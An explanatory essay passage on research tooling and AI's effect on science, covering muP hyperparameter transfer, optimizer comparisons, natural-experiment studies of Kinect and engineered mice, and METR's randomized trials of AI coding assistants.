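Hyperparameter transfer reduces the compute needed to tune settings such as the learning rate by using smaller models instead of shorter runs. Normally, the best learning rate for a small model is wrong for a large one. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs, so if every input is 1 and every parameter shifts by 0.01 in the same direction, an output of a layer with 256 inputs moves by 2.56. With 4,096 inputs it moves by about 41, which could destabilize training. A method called muP corrects for this by scaling each layer's learning rate and starting parameter values according to its width. In this example, it would divide the larger layer's learning rate by 16, so the output would again move by 2.56.

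In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used muP to transfer the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model once. The theory behind muP covers changes in width. For changes in depth or length of training, Yang and colleagues relied mainly on experiments showing that the settings still worked reasonably well.

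Wen and colleagues transferred settings without such a theory. They found good settings for smaller models at 12 combinations of model size and amount of data, fitted a formula to those settings, and used it to predict settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. To check the prediction for AdamW, they also tuned the larger model directly. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the lowest they found.

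Hundreds of short trials also need organizing. An experiment tracker such as Weights & Biases saves the settings and loss curve of each run, and a job scheduler such as Slurm keeps a queue of runs and starts each one when GPUs become free. These tools mainly save researchers time on experiments they would run anyway. Public records can help others more. Wen and colleagues published theirs with the code, so another researcher can look up a setting instead of rerunning it.

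### Do small results hold in large models?

All these savings depend on the results of small experiments holding for large ones. Wen and colleagues tested this for optimizers with an unusually careful design. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, though they tested only a few optimizers at the largest size. They also varied the amount of training data from one to eight times the standard "Chinchilla" guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter.

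For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change lowered it by that much. They then calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match each optimizer's final loss. If AdamW needed 13 billion tokens to match the loss another optimizer reached with 10 billion, that optimizer had a speedup of 1.3.

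Many of the alternatives to AdamW had come with claims of a twofold speedup, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, all treated updates as matrices. Their speedup shrank from as much as 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, their lower loss no longer led to better results on standard tests. With eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, Muon averaged 66.98 on these tests and AdamW averaged 67.15.

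Wen and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This prediction is much less certain than the measurements, because it extrapolates from 16 runs to a model almost six times as large as any they trained. Moonshot successfully trained Kimi K2, a far larger model, with a variant of Muon. That shows Muon can work at such a size, but it was not a controlled comparison with AdamW, which might have done as well.

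In a study published at about the same time, Semenov and colleagues (2025) got a different ranking, with two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars, beating Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update. The most thoroughly tuned experiments in the Semenov study used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while those of Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, which favours optimizers that average the noise away. Wen and colleagues probably chose large batches because they needed them to keep their 128 Google AI chips busy, so a testbed's hardware can influence which idea does best on it.

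A later study, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), suggests that poor transfer of settings caused much of the decline. When the researchers adjusted the learning rate and other settings for model size using rules based on muP, Muon kept a speedup of about 1.4 times over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling rules, the advantage quickly vanished. This is encouraging for Muon, but it also means that a good idea can fail at scale because researchers carry over the wrong settings. Neither study shows what happens at the size of Kimi K2.

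The speedrun's gains have held up fairly well at moderate model sizes. Jordan scaled the October 18, 2024 version of the code up to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. The resulting model matched that GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning and cost $233 to train, while doing the same with Karpathy's code cost $576, or 2.5 times as much. On the small model, that version of the speedrun code was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as Karpathy's, so a good part of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in size. In the post that Willison quotes, Karpathy reports beating the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests for about $73, using many improvements from the speedrun. OpenAI's original training run in 2019 cost about $43,000, though better hardware accounts for part of the difference.

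Some speedrun techniques are unlikely to be useful elsewhere. Jordan expects this of methods that impose extra structure on the network, such as capping the scores it assigns to possible next tokens. One contributor's account, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, describes a gain from training on only the first 2,048 tokens of each document, but a model that has to process whole books also needs training on later tokens.

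Testing on a small model can also lead researchers to reject ideas that would work in a large one. In their study of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer. An idea like that may show no benefit at 124 million parameters, in which case it would not set a speedrun record, and successive halving on small models would eliminate it in the first round.

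## Do cheaper tools widen research? The Kinect sensor, engineered mice and publication records

Access to cheap testbeds and open weights may lead people to try a wider range of ideas, or just to do more of the same. The best evidence comes from other research tools, including the Kinect games sensor and engineered mice.

### Why a natural experiment?

Tools usually spread together with money, people and interest, as the frameworks did. If researchers who use a new library publish on twice as many subjects as those who don't, the library may have broadened their work. It may also be that well-funded laboratories, which would have branched out anyway, adopted it first. Comparing the same researchers before and after they adopt the tool doesn't solve the problem, since their funding and interests may have changed too.

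Randomly assigning a tool to some researchers would show how it affects their work, but nobody can do this with software that anyone can download. Economists therefore look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event gives a tool to one group but not another, for reasons unrelated to what either group planned to study.

They then usually compare changes instead of levels. If the group affected by the tool goes from 10 papers a year to 14 while the other goes from 8 to 9, the estimated effect is 4 − 1 = 3 papers a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows for groups that start at different levels and for trends that affect both. It assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the tool. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups' publication counts moved in parallel before the tool arrived.

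The check often fails. In *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, Ochiai and Matsuo (2025) applied the method to deep learning, which took off after AlexNet's success in 2012, by comparing the five years before with the five years after. At computer vision conferences, the number of neural network papers grew by 42 percent relative to other papers. But in five of the six fields studied, the two kinds of paper were already following different trends before 2012. The exception was classical AI, where the relative growth was only 5 percent. Deep learning's success also came out of the research it is supposed to have changed, so it wasn't an outside event.

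### A games controller becomes a research tool

In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a $150 add-on for its Xbox games console that let people control a game by moving their bodies. It combined a camera, a depth sensor and software that tracked movement in three dimensions. Researchers were also working on tracking movement, a problem known as motion sensing. Before Kinect, they wrote their own programs to work out depth from ordinary images, or paid $10,000 to $20,000 for a 3D camera and then wrote programs to clean up its poor pictures.

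Microsoft hadn't intended Kinect for research, and at first it threatened to work with the police to stop people from tampering with the device. Adafruit, an electronics company, responded by doubling the prize it had offered for a free program that would connect Kinect to other machines. A week after the launch, Héctor Martín, a Spanish student who didn't own an Xbox, won the prize by writing one. Novices could then get usable 3D motion data without specialist programming.

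In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) used this surprise as a natural experiment. They compared papers from the four years before the launch with papers from the four years after, using IEEE Xplore, a large database of computer science and electrical engineering research. Their sample included 12,549 researchers who had published on motion sensing before Kinect, 9,590 who first did so afterwards, and 160,845 others.

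They matched the first two groups with people from the third who, before Kinect, had about as many papers, citations and coauthors and a similar spread of subjects. They also matched newcomers on closeness to the field. Someone who had written a paper with a motion-sensing researcher counted as closer than someone who had written only with one of that researcher's coauthors.

Furman and Teodoridis measured the variety of each person's work with a topic model, a statistical method that sorts texts by their vocabulary. It uses only the abstracts, with no preset list of subjects. If "depth", "camera" and "gesture" often appear together, the model groups them into a topic. A paper on sign language might then score 70 percent for that topic and 30 percent for one about translation. The model produced about 50 topics for each year. Furman and Teodoridis counted the different topics in each person's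 papers, both with and without repeats.

The newcomers' output rose from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while their matched controls' output fell from 1.09 to 1.02. Relative to the controls, the newcomers' output grew by about 67 percent, or by 65 percent in a fuller calculation that also allows for career length. The table gives the main results, all relative to matched controls.

| | Already in motion sensing | Newcomers | Newcomers, without their motion-sensing papers |
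|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Topics, including repeats | +8% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics | +5% | +43% | +21% |

After the $150 Kinect took over part of their job, existing specialists published slightly more, on slightly more topics. The effect was larger for those who had concentrated most on motion sensing. One specialist adapted computer vision methods to diagnose malaria and detect tumours. A newcomer who had worked on sound waves began combining sound and video to detect seizures in infants.

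The newcomers' figures are less reliable than they look because newcomers chose to take up Kinect. By definition, they published on a new subject after the launch, and the controls did not. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers removes the automatic part of the difference, but a researcher with a new grant and several new students would still have been more likely both to try Kinect and to branch out in other ways. Furman and Teodoridis defined the specialists by what they had published before the launch, so the estimates for specialists are less affected by this self-selection. Those estimates are also small, since a 5 percent increase in different topics is about 0.16 of a topic a year.

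People who write more papers also tend to cover more topics. The newcomers' paper count and topic count, including repeated topics, both rose by 65 percent, so the average paper covered no more topics than before. Much of the extra variety may therefore come from more papers rather than more adventurous projects.

A similar problem affects the finding that researchers moved further from their earlier subjects. Furman and Teodoridis paired each of a researcher's topics from last year with each topic from this year, added up the distances, and divided the total by the number of topics last year. Suppose someone had two topics last year and has three this year, and every distance is 0.8. The six distances add up to 4.8, which divided by two gives 2.4. With five topics this year, the result is 4, although none of the topics is further away. On this measure, the specialists moved 7 percent further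 than their controls and the newcomers 66 percent further, but part of that must reflect the larger number of topics.

A different measure gives some support. IEEE, the engineering association behind the database, sorts papers into 51 fixed categories. Relative to controls, how evenly a person's work was spread across these categories rose by 7 percent for specialists and 32 percent for newcomers. The specialists' work actually became less varied on this measure, but the controls' work narrowed more.

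Kinect was also far cheaper than earlier 3D cameras and received enormous publicity, and the study can't separate these effects from the automation. The low price matters little here, since saving money and saving work both make experiments feasible. The publicity is more of a problem, since some researchers who could already afford the earlier cameras may have taken up motion sensing because they had heard of Kinect.

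### Easier access to engineered mice

The second natural experiment changed who could use an existing tool. *Of Mice and Academics*, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), studies genetically engineered mice, which often imitate human diseases. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Onco mice, which carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice, in which scientists can switch a gene on or off in one type of tissue. Universities had to buy expensive licences and report to DuPont on their research every year.

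In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that replaced these conditions with a one-page form and a small fee. The agreements did not cover knock-out mice (mice with a disabled gene), which were already freely available, so those mice could serve as a comparison.

Scientists who create a new mouse strain describe it in a paper, and others who use the strain normally cite that paper. Murray and colleagues followed citations to 2,171 such papers. If a citing paper had a keyword that no earlier paper on the same strain had used, they took this as a sign of a new research direction.

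Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, a lecture at the Collège de France, presented the effect sizes. Relative to other mice, citations to the newly accessible ones rose by 22 percent in the first three years and by 43 percent in the next three. Over the whole period, the results differed between newcomers and people who had used the mouse before:

| Citations to the newly accessible mice | Change relative to other mice |
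|---|---|
| From lead scientists new to that mouse | +38% |
| From lead scientists who had cited it before | +14% (could be chance) |
| From papers with keywords new to that mouse | +26% |
| From papers without new keywords | −8% (could be chance) |

This is good evidence of a gain on the extensive margin, because the growth came mainly from new people and new subjects. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains why cost would have this effect. A laboratory will pay for a licence to continue a proven line of work, but it may not pay a large sum in advance to test an unconventional idea that could easily lead nowhere. Consistent with this, citations rose more for Cre-lox mice (47 percent), which had been very hard to get, than for Onco mice (27 percent), which scientists had often obtained informally.

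The sample, however, contained only 28 papers on Cre-lox mice and 102 on Onco mice. When the researchers allowed for a trend in citations, most of the sudden jump disappeared and the effect looked like an increase of about 5 percent a year. A gradual rise is plausible, because news of the agreements and the mice themselves would have taken time to spread, but it is harder to attribute to one event. Some laboratories may also have switched from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox one, which would raise citations for the Cre-lox mouse without any increase in research overall. A keyword that is new for one mouse may be common in the rest of biology.

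### AlphaFold and neglected proteins

A more recent natural experiment comes from AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind AI model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Biologists otherwise have to work out these shapes through long and expensive experiments. In July 2021, they gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes almost overnight. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins whose shapes had been unknown with proteins whose shapes were already available.

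Basic research on the previously unknown proteins rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the others. Researchers kept doing experiments to determine protein shapes at nearly the same rate, and they seem to use the predictions to help with them. Hill and Stein have so far found no sign that early drug development has moved towards the same proteins.

### Did AI research become narrower?

The Kinect study followed individual researchers and the mouse study followed individual strains, so neither measured whether a whole field became more varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) tried to measure this for AI in *A narrowing of AI research?*. They ran a topic model on AI papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a site for sharing papers before peer review, and calculated the field's variety in three ways.

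The simplest measure is balance, or how evenly papers are spread across topics. Suppose a field has four topics with 25 percent of the papers each. The chance that two randomly chosen papers share a topic is 4 × 0.25² = 25 percent. If one topic has 70 percent of the papers and the other three have 10 percent each, the chance is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52 percent, so the field is less varied although it still has four topics. The Rao-Stirling measure also accounts for how different the topics are. A field divided between image recognition and logic counts as more varied than one divided between two kinds of image recognition. The last measure, from Martin Weitzman, the economist who wrote *Recombinant Growth*, depends only on the distances between topics, not on how many papers each has.

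Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and then mostly levelled off. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another topic model and another way of identifying AI papers. They usually found the same pattern, though some versions showed a decline. This is better evidence for stagnation than for narrowing. Since 60 percent of the AI papers in their data date from after 2018, a large increase in the number of papers added little variety.

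Variety stopped rising soon after TensorFlow and PyTorch came out in 2015 and 2016, but the study is descriptive and can't show whether the frameworks were the cause. Large companies were also investing heavily in deep learning in those years, and Theano had been available throughout the period when variety was growing.

It does show that companies and universities worked on different things. In random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, papers with at least one author employed by a company were less varied on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects like language, image recognition, online recommendations and computing hardware, and did less work on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. But MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were also among the narrowest organizations for their size, along with Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organizations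 are very uncertain.

The data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so the study can't tell us how varied AI research is now.

### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of AI's effects on research. It covers 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics because those fields develop AI methods themselves, so its results describe people who apply machine learning to other sciences, not machine learning researchers.

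Hao and colleagues used the language model BERT to find papers in which scientists had used AI, and identified 310,957, or 0.75 percent of the papers they searched. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. This may be because productive scientists adopt new methods sooner. The gap remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

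To measure the range of topics, they used another language model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which works like a position on a map. Papers on similar subjects get similar lists, so they sit close together. They then drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how widely each batch was spread. The spread of the AI papers was 4.63 percent smaller. It was also smaller in each of the six sciences and in over 70 percent of more than 200 smaller fields.

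Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction of science's focus, but their measurement doesn't establish that. They compared AI papers with other papers, so they didn't measure how AI changed the range of science as a whole. Adding AI papers to the existing literature can't reduce its range of topics. That range could shrink only if scientists gave up other subjects to write AI papers. Because AI papers are such a small share of the total, any overall loss so far is probably small, though it could grow as more scientists adopt AI.

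The clustering probably occurs because AI methods need a lot of data, and scientists used them disproportionately in areas where data was plentiful. A topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. AI users may neglect questions for which little data exists, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena.

However, the average AI paper and the papers that cite it together cover a 3.46 percent wider range of topics than a comparable family of non-AI papers. But papers that cite the same AI paper are 22 percent less likely to cite each other than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", in which people work on the same popular subject with little interaction and sometimes duplicate each other's work.

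*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, associating the use of AI with more citations and more recombinant novelty, meaning newer combinations of existing knowledge. The benefits depend on how scientists use AI, and work that adapts it creatively to a field does especially well on some measures. These findings are also correlational. They are compatible with the clustering that Hao and colleagues found, because a thousand papers can each contain a new combination while all applying AI to the same few data-rich subjects.

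### Wider for each researcher, narrower for the field

A tool can widen the range of topics each researcher works on while concentrating the field as a whole on the same topic. Suppose a field has four groups of equal size, each working on a different topic. When Kinect arrives, all four start a second line of work on motion sensing, which takes up half their projects. Later, two of the groups drop their old topics and work only on motion sensing.

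| | Average topics per group | Topics in the field | Chance that two random projects share a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Kinect | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Every group adds motion sensing | 2 | 5 | 31% |
| Two groups drop their old topic | 1.5 | 3 | 59% |

After the first change, every group is more varied and the field has gained a topic, but the field's projects are more concentrated. After the second, the average group still covers more topics than it did at the start, but the field has lost two of its original four. Whether a tool narrows a field therefore depends on what people stop working on, and neither the Kinect study nor the mouse study measured that.

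The Kinect data show a mild version of this. Among researchers publishing in the IEEE database for the first time, the share with a paper on motion sensing rose from 1.0 percent in 2010 to a still small 2.5 percent in 2014. Newcomers to motion sensing broadened their work by moving into a subject that others were entering too.

Klinger and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern in AI. Between 2018 and 2020, research within individual organizations tended to become more varied, while the variety of research across the field had stalled. This could happen if many organizations were adding the same topics. However, most of the estimates are too uncertain to rule out no change.

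AlphaFold had the opposite effect and drew biologists towards neglected proteins, perhaps because it supplied information about proteins that had lacked it. Most AI methods need large amounts of existing data, so they are most useful on subjects that already have plenty. This explanation for the difference fits the studies, but none of them tested it.

### What carries over to machine learning software

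The Kinect case is fairly close to machine learning because the study looked at computer scientists and electrical engineers. Kinect also replaced a skill, much as automatic differentiation replaced deriving gradients by hand. If the comparison holds, frameworks should have modestly increased the variety of experts' research, with a larger increase for people without that skill.

Kinect arrived suddenly and had no close substitute near its price, whereas PyTorch's first users could already get gradients from Theano or TensorFlow. The release of any single framework therefore probably changed less. Researchers using a framework also still have to find their own GPUs, while a $150 sensor removed most of the cost of collecting motion data. When computing power is an experiment's main expense, better software may widen the range of ideas much less than Kinect did.

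The engineered mice are a better comparison for open weights. Like a pretrained language model, a mouse strain is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and a company can set terms for how outsiders use either one. The mouse evidence suggests that open weights should attract new people with new questions. But biologists had thousands of strains to choose from, while many researchers who use open-weight models concentrate on Qwen.

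Every tool also favours some experiments over others. Kinect made motion sensing easy indoors but worked badly in bright sunlight, so it helped much less with tracking people outdoors. GPU libraries similarly sped up ordinary convolutions but did little for capsule networks. A tool that favours the most popular operations, as these libraries do, is more likely to concentrate a field's research on fewer ideas than one that works equally well for unusual ideas, as automatic differentiation mostly does.

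None of these studies isolates the effect of a framework or a language model on the variety of machine learning research. Hill and Stein come closest, because they study the release of an AI model's predictions, but they measure research in biology. The economist Daniel Rock has studied TensorFlow's release, but he measured the value of companies.

FlexAttention might allow a better test. Its release in 2024 immediately made some variants of attention fast and easy to write, but not those that replace the softmax. As with the mice, one could count papers on both kinds before and after the release to see whether new authors and new combinations appeared mainly among the supported variants. The comparison would be misleading if FlexAttention's developers had chosen to support variants that were already becoming popular.

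## Trials of AI coding assistants by METR

Nobody had handed out Kinect or the engineered mice at random, so economists studied them through natural experiments. AI coding assistants, meaning any AI tools that help write code, can be tested more directly. METR, which classified the speedrun's records, paid programmers to work without the assistants on randomly chosen tasks. The tasks were mostly bug fixes and new features, not experiments, but writing and fixing code also takes up much of the human time in a machine learning experiment.

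### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the first trial, which involved 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed and broke up any that would take more than two hours. One job was to fix a program for splitting text into sentences, which returned every extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer predicted how long each job would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent,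 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers worked on 246 jobs, earned $150 an hour and reported how long each job took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

Earlier studies of developers at work had found that AI raised output by 14 to 51 percent, but they measured output with counts such as lines of code or submitted changes. An assistant can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. Becker and colleagues set the list of jobs before randomly assigning which ones allowed AI, so AI could not inflate the number of jobs.

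The jobs took 19 percent longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent longer, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing the work they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts who saw the trial's design had predicted larger savings, with economists forecasting 39 percent and machine learning experts 38 percent.

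This finding concerns early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their own code extremely well. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues investigated 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. They warn that many of these factors are specific to this kind of work and that later models might well speed up the same developers. Researchers testing a new idea often start from unfamiliar code, where even the early-2025 tools might have helped.

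The developers' misjudgement is harder to dismiss as out of date. They got the direction of the effect wrong, and their estimate was almost 40 percentage points from the measured result. Much of the evidence about research software consists of similar estimates, such as Bottou and LeCun's impression that SN had reduced development time.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more varied projects. It had 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results, and reasons not to trust them, the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

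| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18 percent cut in task time makes a developer 1.22 times as fast, while a 4 percent cut makes little difference. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so AI may have had no effect. Based on conversations with the participants, METR still thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

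The figures are suspect partly because the most enthusiastic users of AI did not take part. More developers than before refused because they did not want to do half their work without it. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

Participants chose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it.

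Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can change the result considerably. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 1.9 hours each and the other two take half an hour each. AI cuts the total for all ten from 20 hours to 16.2, or by 19 percent. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the total falls from 16 hours to 15.2, and the measured saving is only 5 percent.

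Selection continued after tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that forbade it. If developers mainly abandoned slow tasks, the remaining ones made working without AI look faster than it was.

Time also became hard to measure because some developers ran several agents at once. If a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does an unrelated job during the 30 minutes it runs, the task takes 40 minutes by the clock but only 10 minutes of the developer's attention. Either figure could reasonably count as the time the task took. Some developers' finished work also differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the times are not strictly comparable.

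METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It adds that the selection seems to affect only a minority of people and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing people probably include the heaviest users of AI, and better tools will make it even harder to find people willing to work without them.

### Two models on the same task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study that Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud published on November 30, avoids both kinds of refusal. Every participant had an AI model to work with, and they all did the same task, so nobody could withhold it. The study randomized only which model they used, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

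They had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. This task is much closer to machine learning research than the earlier ones, and a script that runs twice as fast halves the GPU time of every later experiment that uses it.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. These hours count active human time, which avoids confusion over agents that run in the background but leaves out the computing power those agents use.

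The factor of 1.8 compares one AI model with another. Both groups used AI, so the study cannot show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. It also does not make sense to multiply 1.8 by a figure from the earlier trials, because those trials involved different people and a different kind of work.

A large saving in time can also mean only a slightly better result, because the easy improvements usually come first in this kind of work. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 21 in four hours, and then need another four hours to reach 20 minutes. If people with Fable 5 reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, they are 1.8 times as fast, but at that point their script runs only about a minute faster than the other group's.

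When a test has only one task, a model may also do well because the task happens to suit it. This task has a clear score, since an agent can time the script, change it and time it again. The agents that wrote fast GPU kernels had the same advantage. Much research has no such score, because the difficulty lies in deciding what to test or what a result means.

### The tasks nobody would have done before

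All three studies randomly assigned which tools a person could use after the task had been defined. They therefore measure how quickly people do a given piece of work (the intensive margin), not whether AI also leads people to attempt work they would otherwise never have started.

The tasks that developers withheld hint that AI was making new work feasible. A developer who withheld a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without might have done it anyway, in which case AI would have saved him 18 hours. He might also never have spent 20 hours on it, in which case AI made it feasible. METR did not establish which was more common, though it could have asked participants to list the tasks they withheld and say what they would have done with each one without AI. More direct evidence comes from developers who told METR that they attempted different types of task once they had agents.

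Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, explain why such changes make the benefit of AI hard to express as one number. In their model, a person with limited time picks the most valuable mix of tasks. AI makes some tasks faster, which changes the best mix.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and can do two kinds of work:

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
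| Main experiment | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Side analysis | 20 | 2 | 5 |

Without AI, the researcher spends the week on four main experiments, worth 40 in total. A side analysis would take twice as long as an experiment and be worth half as much. With AI, a side analysis produces more value per hour than an experiment. If ten side analyses are worth doing, they take 20 hours. The researcher can do four experiments in the remaining 20 hours, which brings the value of the week's work to 90.

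There are three ways to calculate the uplift, the factor by which AI raises the researcher's speed or output. The researcher's old work, four experiments, takes 20 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 2. The value of the week's work rises from 40 to 90, an uplift of 2.25. The new mix of work would have taken 240 hours without AI and now takes 40, an uplift of 6. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the uplift in value lies between the other two under certain assumptions, such as that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles the total value.

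A researcher who estimates how long this week's work would have taken without AI will report the factor of 6, although the work is only 2.25 times as valuable as a week's work without AI. The researcher now does two kinds of work instead of one, but most of the gain in value didn't require the new kind, since eight main experiments alone would have been worth 80.

Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take up only because AI has made it quick. One of the two began building personal apps when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. They argue that these apps cannot have been worth much, or he would have built some before.

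Their argument only shows that the work was worth less than the time it used to take. If it used to take little time, it can't have been worth much, but a project that would have taken 1,000 hours could have been worth 900 hours of work and still not have been worth starting. If a student could not have written the code at all, the absence of the experiment is almost no evidence about its value. New experiments are probably less valuable on average than the ones people already did, as in the example of the twelve ideas, but some could be worth a great deal.

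METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The median answer was that AI made people 3 times as fast, while the median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. This difference would be expected if people spend some of the saved time on less important work.

The exact figures are not very reliable, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded and the first trial had shown how wrong such estimates can be. Of the seven respondents who gave the most extreme answers, two had public work that METR could check, and METR concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed when they track how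 much AI accelerates their research. It examined this acceleration in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### A trial with a free choice of experiments

To measure the range of feasible experiments, a trial would have to assign tools at random and let people choose their experiments. For example, 100 machine learning researchers could each get four weeks, 200 GPU-hours and a broad goal, such as making a small language model learn more from the same text. Half, chosen at random, would get a strong coding agent, and the other half a weaker one. As in METR's pilot, giving everyone some AI should mean fewer people refuse to take part.

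Before learning which agent they will get, the researchers list the experiments they would run with each. The organizers then save every run, including the failures, and count runs that differ only in their settings as one experiment.

An experiment that a researcher lists only for the stronger agent may belong to the extensive margin, meaning the researcher would not have run it otherwise. But researchers could misjudge this as badly as the developers misjudged their speed. Comparing the researchers who have the stronger agent with the other group gives a better estimate. If 30 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second write their own GPU kernel, the stronger agent led about a quarter of its users to write one when they otherwise would not have.

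The trial should measure the variety of experiments separately from their number, which the Kinect study could only partly do. Suppose one researcher runs 10 experiments of 6 different kinds and another, with the stronger agent, runs 20 experiments of 8 kinds. If 13 of the 20 are of one kind and the other seven are all different, ten of them drawn at random would cover only 4.5 kinds on average, fewer than the first researcher's 6. The stronger agent would then have widened the second researcher's range only by increasing the number of experiments. The organizers should also pool the experiments in each half of the trial before counting kinds, because an agent might suggest the same new idea to everyone.

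Judges could rate a random sample of the experiments without knowing which agent each researcher used, and the organizers could repeat the most promising ones with new random seeds. Without these checks, researchers would get credit for experiments that differ only in trivial ways.

Paying 100 people for four weeks of full-time work in such a trial would cost $2.4 million at $150 an hour, the rate in METR's first trial, before any computing costs. Because researchers differ so much from each other, randomizing people would also give less precise results than randomizing tasks in a trial of the same size, as METR points out. If the 200 GPU-hours ran out early, the stronger agent might seem to add little only because researchers couldn't do more runs. Giving some people in each group more GPU-hours would show whether this had happened.

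### Faster code, poorer understanding

An experiment is only useful if the researcher can interpret it, which usually requires knowing what the code did. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code an agent has written for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was already an old model.

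Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But when asked about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece was for, they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the chatbot group understood the code better than about 79 percent of those who had used the agent.

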